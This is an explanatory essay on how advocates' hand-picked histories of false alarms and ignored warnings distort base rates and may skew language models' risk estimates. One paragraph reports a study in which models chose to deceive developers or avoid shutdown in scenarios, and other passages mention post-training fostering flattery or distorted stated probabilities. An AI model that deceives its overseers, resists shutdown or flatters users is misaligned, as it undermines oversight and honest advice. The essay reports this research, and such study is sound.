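# How Advocates' Selected Evidence in Training Data Skews Language Models' Beliefs about Technological Risk

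## Training corpora, base rates and what a model believes

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, its training corpus, which also supplies most of the facts in its answers. People now ask such models how dangerous new technologies are and get numerical estimates. For decades, people arguing a case about technology have searched its history for episodes that support them, and other writers have repeated the best ones. This selection could well skew a model's estimates. Researchers have trained models on several kinds of one-sided text, but apparently nobody has directly measured how a hand-picked set of historical cases changes a model's estimate of technological risk.

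Suppose two people are asked how often warnings about a new technology come true. One has read only about foolish fears, such as those on Pessimists Archive, a website about technophobia and moral panics that offers old fears as an "antidote to fear of the new". The other has read only about ignored warnings, such as the case studies of hazards in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The first person will probably answer "hardly ever", and the second "usually".

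Selected evidence can mislead readers even when every statement in it is true. Suppose history holds 100 warnings about new technologies, of which 20 came true. A collector of foolish fears accurately documents 30 of the 80 false alarms, and a collector of ignored warnings documents 15 of the 20 that came true with equal care. The first collector's readers see no warnings that came true, while the second's see only warnings that did. Reading both books does not fix the problem. Across the two, 15 of 45 warnings came true, which is a third rather than the real fifth, and that proportion depends on how many cases each collector chose to include.

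### Base rates and selected truths

The one-fifth share that both readers missed is a base rate, the proportion of cases in a class that have a given outcome. The class, here the 100 warnings, is the reference class. Each of the two books is a curated collection, a set of cases or documents that someone chose because they support a conclusion. The distortion they produce is a selection effect, which arises whenever the way people gather cases depends on what the cases show.

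It is hard to choose a reference class for a warning because each warning belongs to several, and the share that came true may differ between them. A toxicologist's warning about a new flame retardant, for example, belongs among warnings about technology in general, warnings about industrial chemicals, warnings from people with laboratory data, and warnings about substances that build up in body fat. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects some versions of the view that a probability is a degree of belief, and some versions of other views, though philosophers often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. Calling a model's probability estimate a belief rather than a frequency therefore does not automatically remove the problem.

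The two readers may also have different classes of fears in mind without noticing. A history of moral panics overlaps only in part with a set of studies on environmental, occupational and consumer hazards. Some of the disagreement between their readers could therefore be legitimate, because fears about manners may not have proved justified as often as fears about poisons. It is very hard for someone reading only one of the books to distinguish this from the unjustified disagreement that comes from choosing cases by their outcome.

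All of this can happen without anyone lying. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, describes an arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to make false statements but does not require full disclosure. The arguer tells the buyer that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones, but leaves out any signs that it is empty. LessWrong's glossary entry on such material, *Filtered evidence*, says that it can still be useful to someone who handles it with care.

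The difference matters in practice because the usual remedies work on false statements. An editor can look up a wrong date and correct it, but a developer who removed every falsehood from a training corpus would leave both imaginary books unchanged, because every entry in them is true. The books mislead through the share of cases they include on each side, which no single sentence in either book contains.

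### How a collection gets into a model

Few developers publish their training data in full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did so in *Olmo 3* for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so readers can trace a web page from the crawl to the model. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced this to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, reduced it to 9.8 billion. Finally, they searched for any stretch of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words of English, that occurred more than once, and deleted repeats while keeping at least one copy.

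Automatic classifiers then sorted what remained by topic and quality. The team dropped low-scoring pages and included the best ones up to seven times. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Web pages supplied 76.1% of it and academic PDFs 13.6%, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. Newer corpora can be larger but are built similarly. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens that includes filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl pages up to October 2025.

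No step in the Olmo pipeline checks whether a web page is true or whether the episodes it describes are typical. The quality classifier's training examples of good text were largely chat transcripts and plain-language answers to questions, so a clearly written article on ten inventions that experts wrongly feared would presumably score rather well.

Training on the corpus then happens in stages. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that in pretraining the model receives the opening of a passage and predicts what follows. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability it gives to the word that came next. After "New Orleans is in", for example, the model should learn to give "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. Ettinger and colleagues add a shorter stage called midtraining,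 with 100 billion tokens of selected text, before post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In one common form of post-training, the model produces several answers to a prompt, people rate them, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as the model getting better at "telling users what they want to hear".

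Pretraining thus rewards a model for matching text, and text is a poor sample of the world even before advocates select evidence. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that people breathe far more often than they die, but "a person dying" is more likely to appear in a corpus because people rarely report breathing. Linguists call this reporting bias. It probably affects warnings too, since later writers have more reason to retell those that were spectacularly wrong or right about something important than those that were mildly wrong or right about something small.

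A curated collection can enter the corpus directly, when a crawler copies the website or PDF that holds it, but its share of the text is tiny. A report of 100,000 words makes about 130,000 tokens, or one part in 45 million of the Olmo mix. Ettinger and colleagues prefer to save small sources for midtraining because they may have no effect in pretraining. If collections matter, it is more likely because journalists, bloggers and writers of popular books repeat their best cases. Deduplication catches copied articles and long copied passages, but it treats a retelling in new words as a new document. One collection can therefore remain in the corpus as a single copy plus any number of paraphrases, most of which will not mention who chose the case or what that person left out.

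### Three things that "belief" can mean

A language model might keep track of what is true because doing so improves its predictions. Humans, similarly, evolved to track the truth in some areas because it helped them leave descendants. Some critics reject all talk of belief in language models, arguing that a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a system was built to do with how it does it. Whether a given model tracks the truth has to be investigated, and the three sources of evidence do not always agree.

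The easiest measure of a model's beliefs to get is its stated probability, the number it gives when asked how likely something is. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how probable it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, a question taken from a survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models seem to have been at least partly repeating published opinion, and Kauk warns that "model outputs are not beliefs".

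The probability a model gives when asked may differ from the one it assumes in other tasks. For example, a model might estimate that 30% of warnings about new pesticides are sound, but draft a monitoring budget for a ministry of agriculture that makes sense only if almost none are. The budget would then be better evidence than the 30% estimate of the assumption behind the model's advice.

The remaining place to look is the model's internal representation, the pattern of numbers inside the network while it processes a claim. Researchers read it with a probe, a small separate program that learns to decode such patterns. In the pesticide example, a probe might show that the model encodes the claim "most pesticide warnings are false alarms" much as it encodes true sentences, whatever number it gave in its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein favour this approach because offering a bet, the classic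 test of human belief, makes little sense for a system that cannot collect winnings. They would count a representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces its output.

Experiments on real models have produced splits similar to the one in the imaginary pesticide model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used this false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model steer through a small grid with walls. They describe three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose it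 anyway. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models can often state their uncertainty accurately but still act as if mistakes hardly mattered, even when the penalties are severe.

How far apart the stated number and the working assumption normally lie depends a good deal on the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one hidden number per case could account for a model's answers to 16 different prompts about that case. They used patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with results to forecast. Writing z for the hidden degree of belief, their rule for a yes-or-no decision was

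log-odds(the model acts) = α + β × log-odds(z), with β above zero.

Log-odds is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). α and β can change from prompt to prompt, but z has to stay the same for all 16. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best of these models, a single stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weak models did much worse, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

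Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, used medical diagnosis to test whether a model's stated probability contains all the information the model acts on. If it does, the model's choice of action should add no further information about whether the patient is ill. The choices did add some, though not much for the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues also point out that post-training could teach a model to state distorted probabilities while something else governs its decisions.

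For strong models, then, asking for a number is a sensible place to start, but the evidence has two limits when applied to technological risk. First, these experiments gave the model a case with specific details, such as a patient's records. A question about the base rate of sound warnings has no such details, and nobody has shown that the agreement carries over to it. Second, Smolin and Wilder measured coherence, which does not guarantee accuracy. A model that had absorbed the list of foolish fears could coherently give the same low number in every setting, even if that number were wrong.

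### Estimate, attitude and behaviour

"Bias about technology" can refer to a change in a model's estimates of risk or in its attitude. An estimate of risk is a claim about frequency or probability, which a good enough historical record could show to be wrong. An attitude is a leaning for or against a technology that shows in the model's recommendations or the tone of its advice, and no historical record can refute it. A model could give an accurate death rate for nuclear power and still write about reactors with distaste.

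In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and 75% of the lists of five recommendations included something related to AI. They do not call this a bias, because there is no established rate at which AI should appear. Salary estimates, however, can be checked against real pay, and the models overestimated it by an average of 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI title, with every other detail unchanged, raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the real difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. A favourable attitude towards AI may have influenced the estimates, but the experiment cannot establish whether it did. The inflated salaries also do not show how the same models would judge the risks of AI.

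A corpus can also change how the model itself behaves. This possibility is peculiar to AI, since writing about asbestos doesn't change what asbestos does. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant could act as its developers intended or do something else, such as deceive them or avoid being shut down. A model trained on the ordinary web mix chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding about 1% of extra text depicting badly behaved AI systems raised this to 51%, while adding a similar amount depicting well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

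A keyword filter for AI-related content flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, which is not a marginal share. But Tice and colleagues recorded which action a model picked, not the probability it would give for an AI disaster. A large stock of warnings about AI might raise that probability, worsen the model's own conduct, or do both, so a test of one does not measure the other.

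## How collections of failed and ignored warnings are made

Everyone who collects old warnings starts with an aim, then needs a rule for which cases to include and a way of deciding which warnings came true. After the collection is published, other people use its cases for their own purposes. Collections differ a good deal at each of these steps, and a few are much better evidence than the rest.

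### Foolish fears

Pessimists Archive gathers old newspaper clippings and invites readers to send in more. It aims to help people debate new technologies without panicking or protecting established businesses, and its supporters back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". It states no rule for including a clipping, but its theme more or less limits it to fears of things that readers now find ordinary. An early warning about radium paint would fit badly, because it would not make anyone less afraid of new things. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, describes how roughly 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium paint between 1917 and 1924, shaping their brushes with their tongues. Eighteen of them had died by 1931.

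Admirers of the archive tend to judge the technology instead of the warning. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, praised the archive for documenting alarm over beneficial innovations such as electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. But a warning about a beneficial technology can still be correct. Anyone who warned in the 1880s that the new electric wires would kill somebody was right. A reader needs the exact claim to decide whether a warning came true, and a short clipping may not contain it.

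The Pessimists Archive newsletter lists Ng's remark among its endorsements, next to one from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen writes in his essay *AI Will Save the World* that the archive's history "makes the pattern vividly clear". Ng wonders whether the site will feature today's statements about human extinction from AI once the alarm dies down. Both men apply a pattern drawn from fears that did not come true to one whose outcome nobody yet knows.

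The archive can be defended well, since it isn't presented as a sample and is good evidence that people can panic about harmless things. Even without a base rate, a handful of its cases is enough to refute the argument that a fear must have some basis because so many people share it.

Older books of "unfounded scares" have clearer rules. The best known is the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), also titled *Facts Versus Fears*. The Council included scares that had drawn wide public attention and had run their course, and it left out breast implants because that dispute was ongoing. Waiting for a dispute to end is sensible because it makes it harder to declare a warning false too early. But the Council broke this rule in its 2004 edition by adding PCBs in farmed salmon, dated 2003–4, and vaccines and autism, dated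 from 1998 with no end.

A scare also had to be unfounded, and the Council itself decided which ones were. It says openly that it intends to show how activists, regulators, some journalists and a few scientists manipulated the American public, and it chose its cases to support that thesis. Two lessons from the collection hold even if the cases are not typical. The first, which is the Council's best defence, is that false alarms do harm by diverting money and attention from serious risks such as smoking. The second is how weak findings turn into panics, for instance when people assume that a chemical which causes cancer in rats at enormous doses will do the same to humans at tiny ones.

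Reason's *Sources* (1998) later recommended the book as a compendium of two dozen "heavily hyped but unfounded health panics", and the Mackinac Center, a think tank, drew on the fourth edition in an article about food scares.

### Ignored warnings

For the 2001 *Late lessons* report, the European Environment Agency commissioned experts to write histories of 14 hazards. Each author had to date the early warnings, analyse how people had used or neglected them, and describe the costs. They dated the first reports of radiation injuries to 1896, a credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a signal for action on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to 1974.

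A study of failure can reasonably select failures, as air-accident investigators examine crashes and not safe landings. The European Environment Agency wanted to learn how institutions come to neglect good warnings, and it acknowledges that too much precaution can also hold back innovation and research. According to its report, misplaced certainty that a product was harmless helped to delay action in most of the cases. But to know whether such certainty is a danger sign, one would also need cases in which officials were equally certain and turned out to be right, and the report has none.

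The editors did invite industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. The search was rather weak, because the editors commissioned expert histories of the ignored warnings but relied on volunteers for the false alarms. Several books of possible examples, including the Council's, were already in print.

*Over-precautionary tales*, a hostile review in the magazine *Prospect* (2002), accepted that the case histories were instructive but attacked the lessons drawn from them. The reviewer argued that governments will never permit anything if they must guard against dangers that nobody has yet imagined. The review then offered its own, much shorter list of selected cases, citing aspirin and penicillin as discoveries with unexpected benefits.

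Campaigners found the report as useful as technology investors find the archive. GMWatch's *European Environment Agency draws key lessons from history on using precaution* (2002) repeated its worst cases, including the asbestos deaths and the collapse of fisheries. The Nature Institute described the second *Late lessons* volume, published in 2013, as covering both past failures and issues such as genetic engineering in agriculture, where early warnings exist and there is still time to act. Going from asbestos to modified crops is similar to Ng's move from bicycles to AI.

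Popular books can be vaguer about their methods. The blog Bayesian Investor (2018) reviewed *Warnings*, by Clarke and R.P. Eddy, and judged them better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they chose. If they didn't explain it, nobody else can repeat or check their selection.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The second *Late lessons* volume tried to fill the gap left by the first. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and websites, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them from a few books, including *Facts Versus Fears*. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had first published the analysis, with the same totals, in a journal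 article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

For each case, they looked first at the conclusions of international scientific panels, then at national reviews, and, failing those, at the research literature. They accepted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a government had taken binding action against a suspected risk, such as a ban or a label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. When scientific panels disagreed, they usually rejected the case. The full list of 88 is divided as follows.

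| Category | Cases | Example | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones | Uncertain or disputed evidence |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism | No government acted |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power | The same source poses other risks |
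| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | Acting against one risk may create another |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin | Both conditions met |

The four accepted cases are an odd group. In 1976, after swine flu infected 12 soldiers at a US army base, the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. It had vaccinated 40 million people when officials suspended the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease among them, and the epidemic never came. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears irrelevant in humans. The US Food and Drug Administration held back approvals of food irradiation from the late 1960s, although later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf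 blight to destroy much of the harvest, but the blight did far less damage than the year before.

Two of these four false alarms were about natural diseases, so saccharin and irradiation are the only accepted false alarms about a product or process. In the swine flu case, the technology was the vaccine, which caused some of the harm.

Requiring that a government acted makes sense for a study of regulation, but it also excludes some of the clearest false alarms on record. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the original study's authors later withdrew their support for its interpretation. Vaccination rates in Britain fell in the meantime, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner class the episode as an unregulated alarm.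 Someone who wants to know how often warnings come true would have to count it as a failed warning. But it would be wrong to add all 11 unregulated alarms to the four false positives, because the category is defined only by the lack of regulation. It includes asbestos in hair dryers, for example, and asbestos is harmful.

Requiring high confidence of no harm has an even larger effect, because it is hard to prove that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its class "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A fear can therefore remain unresolved for decades even while the evidence for it stays poor.

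The definition covers only warnings about imaginary risks, but critics of precaution also complain about heavy regulation of minor ones. Acid rain counts as a real risk because a US government assessment found damage in certain highly sensitive forests, mainly spruce and fir at high altitude, though it found no known harm to most forests. The coding has no category for a warning that was right about the hazard but badly wrong about its size, such as a prediction that acid rain would kill the forests.

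Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected in the same journal that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox said they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as known causes. They also counted a risk as real because a company had contaminated its own product, which presumably refers to benzene in Perrier water. Cox thought these criteria could explain why they found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their overall finding. They suggest that some industry groups deliberately dispute real hazards and complain of over-regulation, which would fill the literature with real hazards wrongly described as false alarms. Cox's explanation and theirs could both be partly right.

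The share of warnings that count as real risks depends heavily on these judgements. Of the 32 cases with a firm verdict, 28 (88%) were real risks. If every case that was not clearly real is treated as a failed warning, the share drops to 28 of 88 (32%). Critics had nominated all 88 because they thought the warnings were groundless. The Council's book supplied 28 of the 88 cases, in whole or in part, and only saccharin and food irradiation held up as regulatory false positives.

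The review is good evidence that published lists of foolish scares contain many warnings that were not foolish. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", but their method cannot support this. They checked cases that other people had already complained about, so they would have missed any needless regulation that attracted no complaint. They also ran no matching search for ignored warnings. They give plausible reasons why false positives might be rare: scientists are trained to avoid them, regulated companies go to court, and rule-making is slow. However, these reasons don't establish how often false positives occur.

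### Cases chosen before the verdict

Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, came closer to a fair sample by using cases that Edward Lawless had already collected in a 1977 casebook of controversies over technology. Lawless's team found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news reports about a technology had worried part of the public, and Lawless chose 45 for close study. From the casebook, Mazur took 31 health warnings made between 1948 and 1971 and judged, about three decades later, which had proved true. Lawless chose his cases before many of the outcomes were known, so he could not easily have selected them by outcome.

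The *Resources* magazine review *True Warnings and False Alarms* gives Mazur's result as 18 valid warnings and 13 mistaken ones. That makes 58% valid, far from the impression given by either the archive or the *Late lessons* reports. Mazur also looked for early signs that separated the two groups, and the clearest was the source of the news. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution proved true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be valid when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health threats. According to *Resources*, warnings that someone had worked to publicise were "no more or less likely to be valid" than those with routine coverage. The amount of text about an alarm therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether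 it was right, which is a problem for models that learn from text.

The sample still isn't random. Lawless meant it to be representative but did not follow any specific criteria closely, and he left out occupational hazards such as mine disasters. Every case had also made the news. One reviewer quoted by Mazur's publisher noted that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that were unheeded, unhyped and later proved true. The sample is also so small that, even if Lawless had drawn the cases at random, 18 out of 31 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 41% and 74%. Mazur found the telltale features by searching these same 31 cases, so they need testing on others. Resources points out that Rachel Carson's warning about DDT, perhaps the most influential of all, had neither of the good signs, since she wrote as a journalist and citizen, shortly after alarms over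 cranberries and the drug thalidomide.

A few cases appear in both studies, sometimes with different verdicts. In 1959 Americans were alarmed by cranberries treated with an allegedly carcinogenic weedkiller. Resources calls this alarm false, and it opens the Council's book, but Hansen and Tickner class it as undecided. They also cite Mazur's book as the source for two more alleged false positives, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, and class both as real risks. If Mazur counted those two as false alarms, adopting Hansen and Tickner's verdicts on all three cases would change the tally from 18 true and 13 false to 20 true, 10 false and one undecided.

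Mercury in fish is a particularly confusing entry, because the 2013 *Late lessons* volume also has a chapter treating it as an ignored warning. The disagreement may be partly about dose. Mercury can be deadly in fish from a polluted bay but harmless in a tin of tuna, and a coder can't tell from "mercury in fish" which warning to judge. BSE, or mad cow disease, has also been classified both ways. It was one of the 14 hazards in the 2001 report, yet the list of 88 includes "BSE and vCJD" (vCJD is the human form) as an alleged false positive that is still unresolved.

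### When somebody heeds the warning

Most warnings predict that a hazard will do harm unless someone acts. If someone acts and the harm never comes, a sound warning looks the same in hindsight as a foolish one. Suppose ten warnings out of twenty are sound, and people heed six of those ten in time. A collector who counts a warning as true only when the harm occurred will find four true warnings instead of ten. This undercount grows as a society heeds more of its sound warnings.

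Bacon is a documented example. Meat processors add nitrites to cured meat to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites react in the body to form nitrosamines, which are known carcinogens. Hansen and Tickner report that the US government decided against a ban because it might have brought botulism back. In 1978 the government required producers to use less nitrite and to combine it with vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. Two decades later, cured meat contained about a fifth as much residual nitrite as before.

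The American Council on Science and Health lists nitrites among its unfounded scares. Hansen and Tickner consider the response to nitrites a sensible one to a reasonable concern, and classify the case under trade-offs. Which of them is right depends on how many cancers the old recipe would have caused, which nobody can observe directly. A careful coder would have to estimate that number, or mark the case as heeded and leave it out of the count.

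Sometimes a comparison can show whether precautions prevented a predicted disaster. Four-fifths of Americans never received the 1976 swine flu vaccine, and the virus did not reappear anywhere else that winter either. The vaccination campaign therefore cannot explain why the epidemic did not come, and the prediction was wrong.

Whether a warning was reasonable when it was made is a separate question from whether it came true. The US Public Health Service began adding fluoride to the water of two cities in 1945, planning to compare their tooth decay with that of other cities over ten years. Enthusiastic dentists persuaded it to promote fluoridation before the trial was over, and the main medical and dental associations had joined in by 1951. Mazur considers this reckless because the evidence on long-term safety was so thin, although a much better case for safety existed by the 1990s. An opponent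 in 1951 might therefore have given a sensible warning that turned out to be mistaken. Hansen and Tickner similarly argue that regulators in 1977 could not have known that the results of saccharin tests in rats would not carry over to people. The share of warnings that come true is therefore lower, perhaps much lower, than the share that deserved attention.

### Lists about AI

People arguing about AI also keep collections, which have the same problems and some new ones. An event enters a list of AI incidents when a system does harm, or nearly does, and somebody notices and reports it. The list will grow as more people use AI or as journalists become more interested, even if the systems are getting safer, because nobody records the uses that went well. The list also contains harms rather than warnings, so it can show that a type of failure happens but not what share of predicted failures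 happen.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) instead selects events for their political usefulness. It covers a dozen events and groups of events from the history of other technologies that activists used to argue for regulation. It includes Dolly the cloned sheep, who harmed nobody, and mad cow disease, which had little to do with genetically modified crops, because opposition to those crops rose in Europe around the same time. AI Impacts rates the relevance of both as low and, unlike most collectors, warns that it did not check whether its sources for some examples were representative.

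Lists of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction over-represent people willing to name a number. Researchers who find the question confused are unlikely to appear, and an editor who wants to interest readers has reason to prefer extreme estimates. Surveying everyone with the same question is better, though it still misses people who do not reply. The researchers in Kauk's comparison disagreed so widely that a compiler could assemble a respectable list of names to support either a very low figure or a high one, and nobody can yet say which of these estimates are any good.

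Lists of past AI panics, such as the one Andreessen alludes to, can only include alarms that are already over. Most of those alarms concerned machines that could not have done what people feared. The warnings often failed because the feared machine was never built, which is little evidence of what would have happened if it had been. Similarly, in the early 2000s some people feared that self-copying microscopic machines would consume the environment, and they called for severe international controls on nanotechnology. Engineers never came close to building such machines. One person compiling a list might count this as a false alarm, while another might count it as an untested warning. Lists also cannot include a warning of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to record it.

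Some people who worry about AI have asked for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. It would record, for instance, whether the people building the technology were among those giving the warning, and whether the argument could have survived scrutiny at the time. Researchers could then test features like Mazur's on many more cases. But the proposal was meant to answer sceptics who say that technology panics are always wrong, so whoever builds the dataset will face the same temptation as every other collector. Fixing the search method and the class of warnings before anyone looks up how each case ended would help, as would giving the coding to people with no stake in the argument about AI. The 150 or more episodes that Lawless's team found and did not use would be a good place to start, if the records survive.

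## How selection distorts an estimated base rate

Until somebody builds such a dataset, most people will learn the history of warnings from collections that favour one outcome. How far this misleads them depends mainly on the inclusion ratio, which is the chance that a true warning gets into the collection divided by the chance that a false alarm does. Someone who collects half of all false alarms but only one true warning in 40 has an inclusion ratio of 1/20. Someone who does the reverse has a ratio of 20, and someone who ignores outcomes when collecting has a ratio of 1.

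Write p for the share of all warnings that are true, and r for the inclusion ratio. For every false alarm in history there are p/(1−p) true warnings. True warnings enter the collection r times as readily, so for every false alarm the collection holds, on average, r times that number. If q is the share of true warnings that a reader of the collection sees, then

q/(1−q) = r × p/(1−p).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

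log-odds(q) = log-odds(p) + ln r.

Selection shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the true share is. That amount doesn't depend on how many warnings there have been or how diligent the collector is. A collector who finds 5% of the false alarms and 0.25% of the true warnings misleads readers as much as one who finds ten times as many of each.

In the example of 100 warnings, the two collectors were extreme cases. The collector of foolish fears had a ratio of zero because he excluded every true warning. A reader of his book would see 0% true warnings whether the real share was 1% or 99%, so the book contains no information about that share.

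Less extreme collectors still distort the estimated base rate a lot. In Mazur's study, the share of true warnings was p = 18/31, or 58%, which gives odds of 18 to 13, or about 1.38. With r = 1/20, the odds fall to 0.069, so about 6% of the warnings in the collection are true. With r = 20, they rise to 27.7, and about 97% are true. Readers who checked every entry could still conclude from the first collection that warnings almost never come true, or from the second that they almost always do.

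### Why a longer list does not help

A bigger collection reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to selection. Suppose a collector with r = 1/20 draws on a history in which 58% of warnings are true. In a list of 100 entries, usually between 2% and 12% of the warnings would be true. In a list of 10,000, the range would usually be between 6% and 7%, which is more precise but still far below 58%.

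On the log-odds scale, the typical random error falls from about 0.4 with 100 entries to 0.04 with 10,000, but the selection error stays at ln 20, or about 3.0. The usual formulas for a margin of error cover only the random error, so a reader who relies on them will be more confident in the estimate from the longer list, even though its selection error is just as large.

### Why two opposite lists do not balance

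Reading both sides did not help in the example of 100 warnings, and it does not help when the collectors are less extreme. Suppose that 20% of warnings are true, that the collector of foolish fears is 20 times as likely to include a false warning as a true one, and that the collector of ignored warnings has the opposite bias. About 1% of the warnings on the first list are then true, compared with about 83% on the second. Someone who reads equal numbers of entries from each list sees about 42% true warnings, more than twice the real share.

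An equal mix of two strongly opposed lists tends towards 50% whatever the true rate is. With p = 58%, for instance, the same two collectors give a mix of 51%, which is fairly close only because the true rate is itself near 50%. If the collectors were perfectly selective, the mix would be exactly 50% and would reflect only the decision to read equal amounts from each list.

People rarely read equal amounts anyway. The volume of each list moves the result a good deal when the true share is 20%:

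| Entries from the list of foolish fears | Entries from the list of ignored warnings | True warnings in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% |
| 25% | 75% | 63% |
| 10% | 90% | 75% |

A mix of 77% foolish fears and 23% ignored warnings would give the correct base rate, but a reader would need to know that rate already to choose the mix. The mix people see depends instead on how many entries each collector published and how often other writers repeated them.

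Averaging the log-odds of the two lists works better than pooling the entries. The odds on the lists are 0.0125 and 5, and averaging their logarithms gives odds of 0.25, which is a probability of exactly 20%. The two selection errors, −ln 20 and +ln 20, cancel because the collectors are equally biased in opposite directions. If the collector of ignored warnings favoured true ones by a factor of 5 instead of 20, the errors would not cancel and the same method would give 11%.

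Pooling the two collections gives the correct base rate if both are exhaustive, because the false alarms and true warnings can then be counted. But most collectors publish only their best cases.

### Working back from a list to the truth

A reader who knows the inclusion ratio can undo the selection by subtracting its logarithm:

log-odds(p) = log-odds(q) − ln r.

Collectors don't publish their selection ratios, and most probably don't know them. Suppose 5% of the warnings on a list are true, and the reader knows only that the collector was between 1 and 50 times as likely to include a false alarm as a true warning. If the factor is 1, then 5% of all warnings are true. A factor of 5 raises that share to 21%, a factor of 20 to 51%, and a factor of 50 to about 72%. The list is therefore consistent with warnings being rarely right and with warnings being right most of the time.

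For comparison, the range of about 41% to 74% for Mazur's 31 cases reflects only sampling error. On the log-odds scale, it is about as wide as the uncertainty facing a reader who has an enormous list but doesn't know whether the collector favoured one outcome by a factor of 4 or not at all. So a small sample chosen without regard to outcome can easily give a better estimate of the base rate than a huge one chosen for its outcomes.

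Even the direction of the selection can be unclear, because the estimate depends on how the cases are judged. Critics of regulation nominated the 88 cases that Hansen and Tickner reviewed, so one would expect false alarms to dominate. If Mazur's 58% share of true warnings also held for this class, which is doubtful, the 28 real risks among the 32 cases with a firm verdict would imply that the critics had favoured true warnings by a factor of 5. Counting every case that was not clearly real as a false alarm would instead imply that they had favoured false alarms by a factor of 3.

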